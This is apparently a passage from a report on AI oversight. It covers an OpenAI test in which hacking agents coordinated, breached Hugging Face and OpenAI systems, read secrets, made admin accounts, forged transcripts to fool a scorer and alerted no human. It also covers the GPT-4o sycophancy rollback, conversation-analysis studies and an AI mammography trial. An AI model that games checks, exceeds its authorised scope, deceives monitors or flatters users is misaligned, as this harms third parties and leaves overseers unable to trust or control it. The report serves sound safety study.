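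The agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on 11 July. OpenAI's alert came more than eight days later, six days after the attack ended. By then, the agents had been able to access the internet for eleven and a half days.

Hugging Face did better despite having less information. An AI model that sorts its security signals helped it detect the intrusion, and the company shut the agents out about two and a half days after they got in. The attack happened on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests the weekend slowed its response.

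### Three warnings before the breach

The clearest warning came on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, when OpenAI's security software detected agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using the package server both as a message board and as a way into the network. The responders had the authority and time to stop the run, but the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary.

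OpenAI does not explain that advice in detail. One plausible reason is that an agent probing a network looks normal during a hacking test. The company acknowledges that such behaviour did not always fit its usual categories of safety or security incident. Its incident response leaders did not understand what the messages between agents meant, even after the server failed in early July.

After that failure, OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they had used. The rebuilt server came online early on 6 July. About 47 hours later, agents reached the internet through it by another route.

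OpenAI had erased the messages but had not changed the models. The research model behind most of the later attack had been trained while agents could use the message board and the internet. OpenAI's later review of its training records found that this kind of probing had sometimes earned the model a reward, which made it more likely to probe again, and closing one route did not change that.

### Who was watching which records

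Many agents wrote openly in their chain of thought about cheating and breaking into other systems. But OpenAI had concentrated its reasoning monitor on internal coding work, so it mostly didn't cover these tests.

OpenAI did have security software that monitored its network and accounts. The alert of 19 July came from this software, which detected unusual account activity while other agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. The alert was unrelated to Hugging Face. If those agents had not attacked OpenAI, the company might have learned of the breach only from Hugging Face, whose investigators had found the name of OpenAI's package server in their evidence.

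OpenAI argues that its commercial safeguards would have helped. In early experiments, the standard instructions and software for its coding agent cut attempts to compromise systems outside the task to less than 1% of the usual rate. The automatic reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company tested.

The argument supports using those safeguards for customers, but it doesn't explain why nobody was monitoring the test. Although a safeguard that blocks attacks would spoil a measurement of how well a model can attack, a monitor can read transcripts and alert a person without affecting the score.

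### Five and a half hours on 19 July

OpenAI's responders began stopping the test 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. The agents did much of their damage to OpenAI during that time. By 14:43 they had used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. They took control of an underlying machine at 15:59 and created an administrator account at 16:48. Responders deleted that account about eight hours later. In the first hours of 20 July they also removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made.

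An effective stop within half an hour of the alert would have come before all of this. But someone first had to connect the unusual account activity with a particular test, and OpenAI had no reliable tool for halting every run of a given kind.

On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to its own breach. Through this request, the two companies learned that each had been investigating one half of the same incident.

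### What 1,200 agents were trying to do

OpenAI invited two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched, about 1,200 found the message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% ran an experimental model that OpenAI had never meant to release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

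Many had started with an impossible task. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the correct answers without doing the tasks. They did not simply submit these answers, because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. Wijk and colleagues think most agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked. In its report, OpenAI puts more weight on a search for solutions as the motive.

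Hiding the answers better should help fix the problem if agents only want the answers, but agents that expect someone to check how they got them also have a reason to interfere with the check. These agents spent much of their effort on ways to falsify their transcripts. OpenAI was not checking how the agents got their answers, so they could have passed by submitting the ones they already had.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labeled the main motive as understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60 agents, and as finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely, and the two motives often overlapped.

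The agents' reasoning also shows that many recognised the limits of their task, though this rarely changed what they did. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." One agent refused to take part. Another proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, but dropped the idea after a second agent objected that this would be social engineering.

No agent alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some treated reporting as outside their task, and others saw no way to do it. A company could give agents a reporting channel and train them to use it, but on this evidence it should not expect them to look for one.

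It is also unclear why the attack slowed. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators the investigators had identified. Wijk and colleagues suspect an outside process ended the runs, but don't know which. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### Reconstructing the attack from records

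The investigators reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. No team could read that much in six days, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. This used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript.

GPT-5.6 Sol missed data and sometimes invented differences between datasets. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change under an innocent description, and the model's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. Because the model had taken part in the attack, the investigators could not rule out that it was shielding other agents, although they saw no specific case of it lying.

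Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, so the record showed one command when another had run. All the examples found were small, obvious tests, but more convincing forgeries would be harder to find. Most transcripts were also missing some activity, and the investigators had to estimate when individual actions happened. They believe they had records of a little over 90% of what the agents did on the message board.

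The copy of the message board is also less reliable because OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that ran the server. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the messages but can't exclude it. An organisation that wants to rely on such records should keep them where the agents can't reach them, and copy them as soon as something looks wrong.

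Hugging Face separately reconstructed the breach from records it held or recovered. Its investigators first tried commercial AI models, which refused to process the attack commands because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The investigators then switched to GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines. The company says the work took hours rather than the usual days. A later timeline from Hugging Face covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

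The transcripts also show agents losing their access on 13 July, so the two reconstructions agree on when the attack ended. But the account of OpenAI's response, including the missed warnings and the hours on 19 July, comes only from OpenAI, because the company's investigation and planned repairs were outside the scope agreed with METR. Much of that account is unflattering to OpenAI, which makes it more believable, but it may still be incomplete.

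### Containment, pauses and later incidents

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and cut the research environment off from the package server. By 23 July it had reported that all work with the affected family of models was shut down. It stopped all training and use of the main research model on 25 July, then found another version from the same family still running and shut it down on 29 July. The company took nine days from when it knew its agents were involved to find everything that needed to stop.

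The wider repairs address several of the failures. OpenAI is extending its reasoning monitor to training and testing, and aims to cover all work in which a model uses tools. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it.

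OpenAI also paused some of the training of its newest models for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until the 28th. A pause gives engineers time to install protections, so its value depends on what they finish before it ends. According to the technical report, published two days before the large run restarted, the tool for halting tests across the company and the system for ending a test automatically when nobody answers a page were still under development.

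On 20 September, an agent in training reached a public chatbot, an early indication of how well the repairs had worked. The alert came far sooner than in July, but the run still continued well past the half-hour limit in the new rule. That rule covers only alerts serious enough to page someone, so the fault may have been in how OpenAI graded the alert. The network block also failed, although separate and overlapping barriers were a central part of the August plan. OpenAI then suspended training of its most advanced models again.

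These two incidents differ too much in size to compare precisely, but they suggest that OpenAI has improved more at detection than at deciding to stop.

### Telling the people affected

Disclosure is part of oversight because the people affected are often the ones who can repair the damage. Only Hugging Face could replace its credentials and inspect its servers. It published its first account three days after shutting the agents out, reported the breach to law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI's announcement came five days later.

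OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it linked the breach to one of its agents. It was much slower to report that another of its agents had entered Australia's Medicare portal, a government health site, in June.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gained access | 11 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI learned of its role | 20 July | 11 August |
| OpenAI told the affected party | 20 July | 10 September |
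| Access to discovery | 9 days | 54 days |
| Discovery to notification | Same day | 30 days |

The 54 days reflect poor detection, but the 30 days that followed are harder to excuse. A company may need some of that time to confirm what happened. Meanwhile, the portal's operators could not search their own logs for this agent or close the gap it had used. By contrast, OpenAI had an immediate reason to contact Hugging Face because it needed credentials cancelled. A rule setting a deadline for telling the affected party would make notification depend less on whether the developer needs something from that party.

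Early accounts can also be wrong. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists changes to the public accounts after the first disclosures. OpenAI, for example, added that agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. Such corrections are normal in an investigation, provided the company dates and explains them. OpenAI's final report still calls one outside service "Organization 1", so other customers of that service can't tell from the report that it was involved.

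### What the reporting rules require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the European Union's AI Act both require developers of the most powerful models to report certain incidents. A voluntary code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets the EU reporting deadline in days.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
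| SB 53: imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
| AI Act: serious incident | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| EU code: serious cybersecurity breach | The same authorities | 5 days after learning that the model was involved |

SB 53 probably did not require a report on either breach. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured. It also includes harm from a "catastrophic risk", an event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage.

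The Hugging Face case might fit only one category, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The agents falsified records, and ExploitGym was not designed to provoke that, so the law's exception for tests that provoke deception might not apply. But the deception must also show a materially greater catastrophic risk, and the agents seem to have aimed it at an automated scorer, so lawyers could argue either side. If the category applied and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its report was due by 4 August.

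The European case depends on which model was responsible. The AI Act's duties apply to models that a company has put on the market, and OpenAI had never released its research model. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, but only about 5% of the agents ran it, with reduced safeguards. If that was enough for the duties to apply, and the breach was serious enough, the code's deadline was 25 July. The Commission could not fine a developer under these rules until 2 August.

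For the Medicare portal, the same five days would have ended on 16 August, more than three weeks before the Australian government heard about the incident. Even a report made on time would have gone to European officials. Neither set of rules requires the developer to tell the organisation whose systems its agents entered, although data breach laws may require it if personal information was exposed.

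### Intent, liability and independent investigation

OpenAI says the agents' actions were unintended and resulted from their attempts to solve the test. Hugging Face has largely accepted this. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

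Critics reply that good intentions do little to excuse OpenAI. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) asks why nobody is charging the company under the American law against computer intrusion. It compares the breach with the Morris worm, an experiment that escaped onto the early internet in 1988, and suggests that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. Intent matters a lot in criminal law, so the comparison doesn't show that OpenAI committed a crime. The case for negligence is stronger, because staff knew on 5 July that agents had taken over a server and the tests resumed two days later.

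The terms of the outside investigation also drew criticism. OpenAI says it worked with the security company CrowdStrike to validate its understanding, and it gave METR unredacted transcripts. But OpenAI set the dates under review and could remove any non-public information from the published version. Wijk and colleagues say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, though they stand by their findings.

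One of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot in a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to trace such behaviour to the training that produced it, and to judge whether a developer's planned repairs would work. METR expects a full investigation of that kind to take weeks or months. It spent six days at OpenAI and did not examine either question.

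## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: finding and reversing a fault across millions of users

An alert about unusual account activity led OpenAI to the agents that had broken into Hugging Face, but a chatbot that flatters people doesn't set off such an alert. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. Within days, users complained that the model was far too agreeable.

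Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate or good for them. If someone plans to quit their job tomorrow without having another, a sycophantic chatbot calls it the right decision. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes how such models win approval by exploiting the quirks of the people who judge their answers, without improving the answers.

Sycophancy fits the definition of misalignment in use awkwardly, because the user may enjoy the flattery and even ask for it. But OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy, so OpenAI, as the operator, didn't want it. The user may not want it either, once the advice has turned out badly.

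### How the update came to flatter

Late in training, a chat model writes answers to many prompts, and several reward signals score them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

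A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has weight w, the total is

reward = w × main signal + (1 − w) × user rating

With w at 0.9, the frank answer scores higher, 0.77 to 0.63. With w at 0.6, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. The order flips when w drops below two-thirds. The reversal would not occur on questions where both signals favour the same answer, so a test made up mostly of those questions could miss it.

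OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, the company had simply blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

### Good test results and uneasy testers

Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on prepared sets of questions about subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly concerned harm by malicious users, although they also covered topics such as suicide. OpenAI also tried the model with a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their preferences between answers and how they used it.

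OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model at length. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of them explicitly flagged, although the company had been discussing that risk for some time. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of that process.

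OpenAI released the update despite the testers' doubts because the other results were positive and the trial users liked it. The company later called this the wrong decision. It was understandable at the time, since a company would release very few updates if it held back every one that felt slightly off to somebody.

But the trial was weaker evidence than it appeared. OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in both training and evaluating the model, so the trial partly measured whether the training had worked as intended. A larger trial would only have measured the same thing more precisely.

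Reading individual chats would not have helped much either. An encouraging reply is often right, so a reviewer who sees only one chat can easily accept it. The fault becomes clear only when reviewers compare many chats and see that the model encourages nearly everybody, including people who needed to hear an objection.

### From public complaints to the rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It expected users to find the change subtle, so it did not announce the update prominently, and users had to work out for themselves that the model had changed.

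Over the weekend, people posted examples online. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a case reported by Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which ChatGPT supplied. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that recent updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025).

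Unlike private ratings, public posts let people compare answers. Someone who is told their business idea is brilliant can't tell whether the praise is routine, but it becomes obvious when they see strangers get the same praise for bad ideas. The user who pretended to have an eating disorder was also testing the model, unlike a trial participant who wanted help.

By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday 28 April it began rolling back to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults across the service. The first people to receive the update had it for about three days before the system prompt changed and five before the rollback was complete.

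It is unclear how much public complaints contributed to the rollback. Engadget attributes the rollback to them, while OpenAI also mentions its own monitoring and does not say which came first.

### What a rollback leaves in place

A rollback reaches every user at once, including those who never noticed a fault, whereas a programmer who corrects a coding agent usually repairs only one session. But a rollback changes only future answers. OpenAI acknowledged that the updated model had fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and the rollback could not undo any action a user had already taken on the model's advice, such as quitting a job.

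OpenAI's two accounts describe no attempt to find or contact people who had received harmful advice. This would have been difficult, because the company would have had to find their conversations among several days of chats and then look at very private material. A public explanation at least gives people who see it a reason to reconsider what the chatbot told them.

The earlier version may have had the same fault in a milder form. Altman had blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", but OpenAI reversed only the most recent one. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, counts at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o. The report links the model to several suicides after long conversations, but it doesn't tie them to the April update, and such links don't prove that the chatbot caused the deaths. These links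 are still a good reason not to assume the restored version was safe just because it came before the faulty one.

### Finding patterns without reading every chat

Anthropic has a tool for studying mass use that keeps most conversations away from human readers. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. An AI model summarises some aspect of each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
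2. The tool sorts the summaries into groups with similar meanings.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group. The tool discards groups that contain too few conversations or accounts, and another model removes any group whose description still reveals private information.
4. Analysts browse the groups, from broad topics down to narrow ones, and can compare them on other measures, such as how often the model refused a request.

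Clio identified the right broad category for 94% of 19,476 artificial chats with known topics, compared with 5% for guessing. Processing 100,000 chats cost about $49, while a person spending one minute on each would need 1,667 hours.

An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in any group description. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) questions this protection and examines how someone might extract private information from the summaries.

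Clio is good at finding patterns that aren't visible in any single chat. It once grouped chats in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the chats broke Anthropic's rules by itself, but investigators found that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. For safety work like this, the company drops some of the privacy steps so that a few authorised staff can trace a group of chats back to the accounts behind it.

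Grouping conversations by topic would probably have missed the GPT-4o fault, because a model that flatters people slightly more about everything creates no new topic. Analysts would have had to think of sycophancy first, then have a model grade how flattering each answer was, and compare the average grade before and after the update. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that Clio can't find a rare event, such as a single case of extreme misuse, or prove that a harmful pattern is absent.

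### How often a chatbot may displace a person's judgement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) combined grouping with grading to analyse 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. They define people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

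For example, someone in a troubled relationship might ask a chatbot whether their partner is manipulative. If it agrees after hearing only one side, it may distort the person's view of reality. If it tells them to put self-protection above communication, it may replace their values with its own. If it writes an angry message that they send unchanged, they may be doing something they would not otherwise have done.

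A transcript rarely shows what somebody truly values. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning signs that a conversation could have one of these effects. A small model filtered out irrelevant chats, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

| Potential for distorting | Example of a severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
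|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The chatbot confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the chatbot's moral guidance | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those about software. Conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs were rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 of them.

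Direct evidence of harm was rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had acted on it. Another 0.018% showed signs that users had acted against their own values. Some had sent messages written by the chatbot and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These rates are probably underestimates, because few people return to a chat to describe what happened next.

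The severe rates are also uncertain because Claude's ratings were checked loosely. Over 95% were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but this measure counts a moderate case rated severe as agreement. If Claude wrongly rated one in ten moderate cases of belief distortion as severe, those mistakes would account for over half of the reported severe cases. The rates could also be too low, because the first filter removed roughly a tenth of the conversations that should have gone on to full rating. Claude was also judging answers from Claude models, which may share its blind spots.

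### Can user ratings serve as an alarm?

Claude.ai has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and Sharma and colleagues graded more than 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 in the same way. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in affected chats with the average for all rated chats:

| What the chat contained | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions | Above average |
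| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| Signs of a distorted value judgement or action, often with regret | Below average |

An alarm triggered by poor ratings could therefore identify a user who sent a message and regretted it, but it would miss one who still believed a false story, even though that person might be in more danger.

Monitoring the average rating would be no better. Suppose users approve of 80% of ordinary chats and 85% of distorting ones, and an update raises the share of distorting chats from 1% to 5%. The overall approval rate would rise from 80.05% to 80.25%, so the fault would look like a slight improvement.

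The study doesn't prove that users approved because of the distortion. People chose whether to leave a rating, and nobody knows how they would have rated a franker answer. This uncertainty matters much more when a developer decides how to train a model than when it uses an alarm based on ratings, because the alarm fails if affected chats get good ratings for any reason.

Instead of training directly on raw ratings, developers can use a preference model, a separate model that learns which answers people prefer and scores new ones. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, using 360 prompts written to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers did not substantially change the share of disempowering ones.

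Ratings are still useful for finding faults that users dislike, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a thumbs-up isn't evidence that a response was free of faults, so a company could grade a sample of its highest-rated chats for sycophancy as well as investigating the poorly rated ones.

### What reaches the developers

A rating is most useful if the conversation comes with it. On Claude.ai, pressing either rating button shares the chat with Anthropic. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes how the company used some of these chats to test new models. The company selected conversations in which older models had been sycophantic, gave a new model the first part as though the new model had written the earlier replies, and checked whether it changed course. OpenAI also tests models on cases that users have flagged, and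 reports the results in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

Public complaints can also bring quick changes. In March 2026, users objected that ChatGPT kept telling them to "take a breath" when they only wanted information, and some cancelled their subscriptions. OpenAI said it had heard the feedback and that a new model, GPT-5.3 Instant, toned this down, according to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor* (2026). Users had reason to complain because the fault irritated them. They have less reason to complain about flattery, and the April 2025 update might have stayed in use longer if its praise had been more subtle.

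These examples show that some reports reach developers, but not what share of them anyone examines. Reports also depend on users happening to notice a problem. In a more systematic audit, volunteers could ask a chatbot to assess the same weak business plan, with half presenting it as their own and half as a rival's. If the chatbot praised the plan mainly when volunteers presented it as their own, they would have found sycophancy even if no ordinary user had complained. They could repeat the test after each update.

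Transluce did something similar with simulated users in August 2026. It ran more than 50,000 conversations in which software played people in a mental health crisis talking to 77 versions of AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about real conversations to make the simulation more realistic. Newer models responded much better to an obvious crisis but sometimes still struggled with less clear cases, such as role-play about suicide.

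### Sycophancy after GPT-4o

In spring 2026, Anthropic sampled one million Claude.ai conversations and found about 38,000 in which people wanted personal guidance. An AI grader judged 9% of these to be sycophantic. The rate was 38% for spirituality and 25% for relationships, but relationships were a much more common topic and accounted for about a third of the sycophantic guidance.

Sycophancy was twice as common when users disputed what Claude had told them, 18% compared with 9%. Pushback often gets a fault fixed in a coding session, but in a conversation about a relationship it can lead the model to abandon a sound answer to please the user.

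Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial training scenarios. In the test with shared chats, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. The company says that many things changed between the two models, so it can't say how much the new scenarios contributed. The test may also favour the newer model, because Anthropic chose chats that had exposed the weaknesses of older ones. Opus 4.7 could have different weaknesses that those chats don't reveal.

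According to Digital Trends, OpenAI says GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) claims that an update in October 2025 cut unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65–80%. These figures measure different things from Anthropic's 9%, so they can't show which company's models flatter less.

OpenAI has also widened its tests. Most earlier evaluations of mental health conversations focused on emergencies, but OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes one that includes everyday stress and difficult relationships. Tests of such ordinary conversations are closer to what the company lacked in April 2025.

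OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o. According to Digital Trends, the company's newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses during long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. At 99%, a conversation with 50 responses would have a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of at least one failure if failures were independent. Failures probably cluster in the hardest conversations, so they would affect fewer people, but each of those people would see more of them on average.

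## Cancer screening with AI: directing human attention and keeping human skill

In breast screening, unlike in most work with AI agents, people often learn later what the reviewers missed. A cancer that radiologists overlook usually causes symptoms or appears on a later scan, and in Sweden a registry records the diagnosis. Researchers can therefore compare two ways of dividing the work between people and AI by counting the cancers diagnosed afterwards.

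European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine every scan. Fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer at a given screening, so the second radiologist spends nearly all their time rechecking scans of women who don't have cancer. Many countries are also short of breast radiologists.

### How the MASAI trial divided the work

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), led from Lund University, tested whether an AI risk score could decide which scans need a second radiologist. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure:

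1. After a woman's scan, a computer randomly assigned it to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read it without AI, and the second could see the first one's assessment.
2. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave the scan a risk score from 1 to 10.
3. One radiologist read each scan with a score of 1 to 9. Two read each scan with a score of 10.
4. The radiologists could see the score. They looked at the images first without further help and then, for scores of 8 to 10, with marks on any suspicious areas.
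5. The radiologists decided whether to call the woman back for more tests. The researchers instructed them to call back the riskiest 1%, except for obvious false alarms.

A person therefore read every scan, and the AI never cleared anyone by itself. The first report covered about 80,000 women:

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 39,996 | 40,024 |
| Cancers found | 244 | 203 |
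| Women called back | 861 | 817 |
| Called back without having cancer | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 46,345 | 83,231 |

The difference of 41 cancers narrowly missed statistical significance, but the full trial of 105,934 women confirmed the difference. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, gives the final rates as 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Radiologists made 44% fewer readings with AI. Nobody measured the time saved, which may be less than 44% because suspicious scans probably take longer to read.

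### Why risky scans deserve more attention

Nearly all the cancers in the first report were in a small share of the scans:

| Risk score | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The scans with a score of 10 made up 7% of the total and contained 85% of the cancers found. (Another 306 scans received no score.)

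A second reading helps only if the scan shows a cancer that the first radiologist missed, so it is worth more on a riskier scan. Suppose that 60 of 10,000 women have cancer. The first radiologist finds 45 of the cancers, and a second radiologist would find a third of those the first one missed. If the riskiest 7% of scans contain 85% of all the cancers, including the missed ones, the expected results are:

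| Scans that get a second reading | Total readings | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 45.0 |
| 7% chosen at random | 10,700 | 45.4 |
| 7% with the highest scores | 10,700 | 49.3 |
| All | 20,000 | 50.0 |

The 700 targeted readings find about 12 times as many extra cancers as 700 random ones would. Reading the other 9,300 scans again would find less than one more cancer.

But the AI group in MASAI had more cancers detected than the group whose scans were all read twice, which targeting alone can't explain. The additional gain probably came from the scores and marks the AI showed the radiologists. Lång and colleagues intended the scores to influence radiologists, expecting them to be less inclined to call a woman back after a low score and more inclined after a high one. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* likewise notes that sorting scans by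 risk may subconsciously shift a radiologist's threshold. MASAI can't show how much of the gain came from the scores and how much from the marks.

The radiologists used their own judgment, calling back only 189 of the 490 women whose scans the AI had flagged as extra high risk. Of those 189, 136 had cancer.

The method depends on the score ranking the dangerous scans high. The 85% in MASAI overstates how well it does this, because it counts only cancers that radiologists found, and they looked hardest at the scans with a score of 10. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies of the same software in which 87–90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10, but only 45% of the cancers diagnosed between screenings did. If the same 45% applied to the cancers the first radiologist missed in the example, targeted second readings would find 2.3 more cancers instead of 4.3.

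A widely used American warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, ranked patients much less accurately. Sánchez describes an outside evaluation covering 38,455 hospital stays, in which the system missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. Hundreds of hospitals had installed it before anyone evaluated it independently. Doctors and nurses saw one alert at a time, which made the overall pattern hard to notice.

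### Cancers diagnosed between screenings

If MASAI's low scores had hidden many cancers, more women in the AI group than in the control group should have been diagnosed after a clear result. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group.

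The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times that in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the upper end of the interval fell just below that limit. A large increase in missed cancers is therefore unlikely, but the result does not establish that AI reduced them.

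Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with AI. The false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. These figures imply that radiologists found about 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group, while only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have been found within two years without AI. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, in which case treating them was unnecessary.

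In the first report, 22 of the 41 additional cancers were still confined to the tissue where they started, and slow-growing cancers of this type may never become dangerous. More encouragingly, Lund University says the additional cancers in the full trial were mostly small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. Sánchez points out that MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

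When MASAI's final results appeared, no other randomised trial of AI-supported breast screening had reported any, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. The trial used one centre for reading scans, one type of scanner and one AI system. Of the 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years' experience, so a less experienced group might not do as well.

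### How wrong advice affects radiologists

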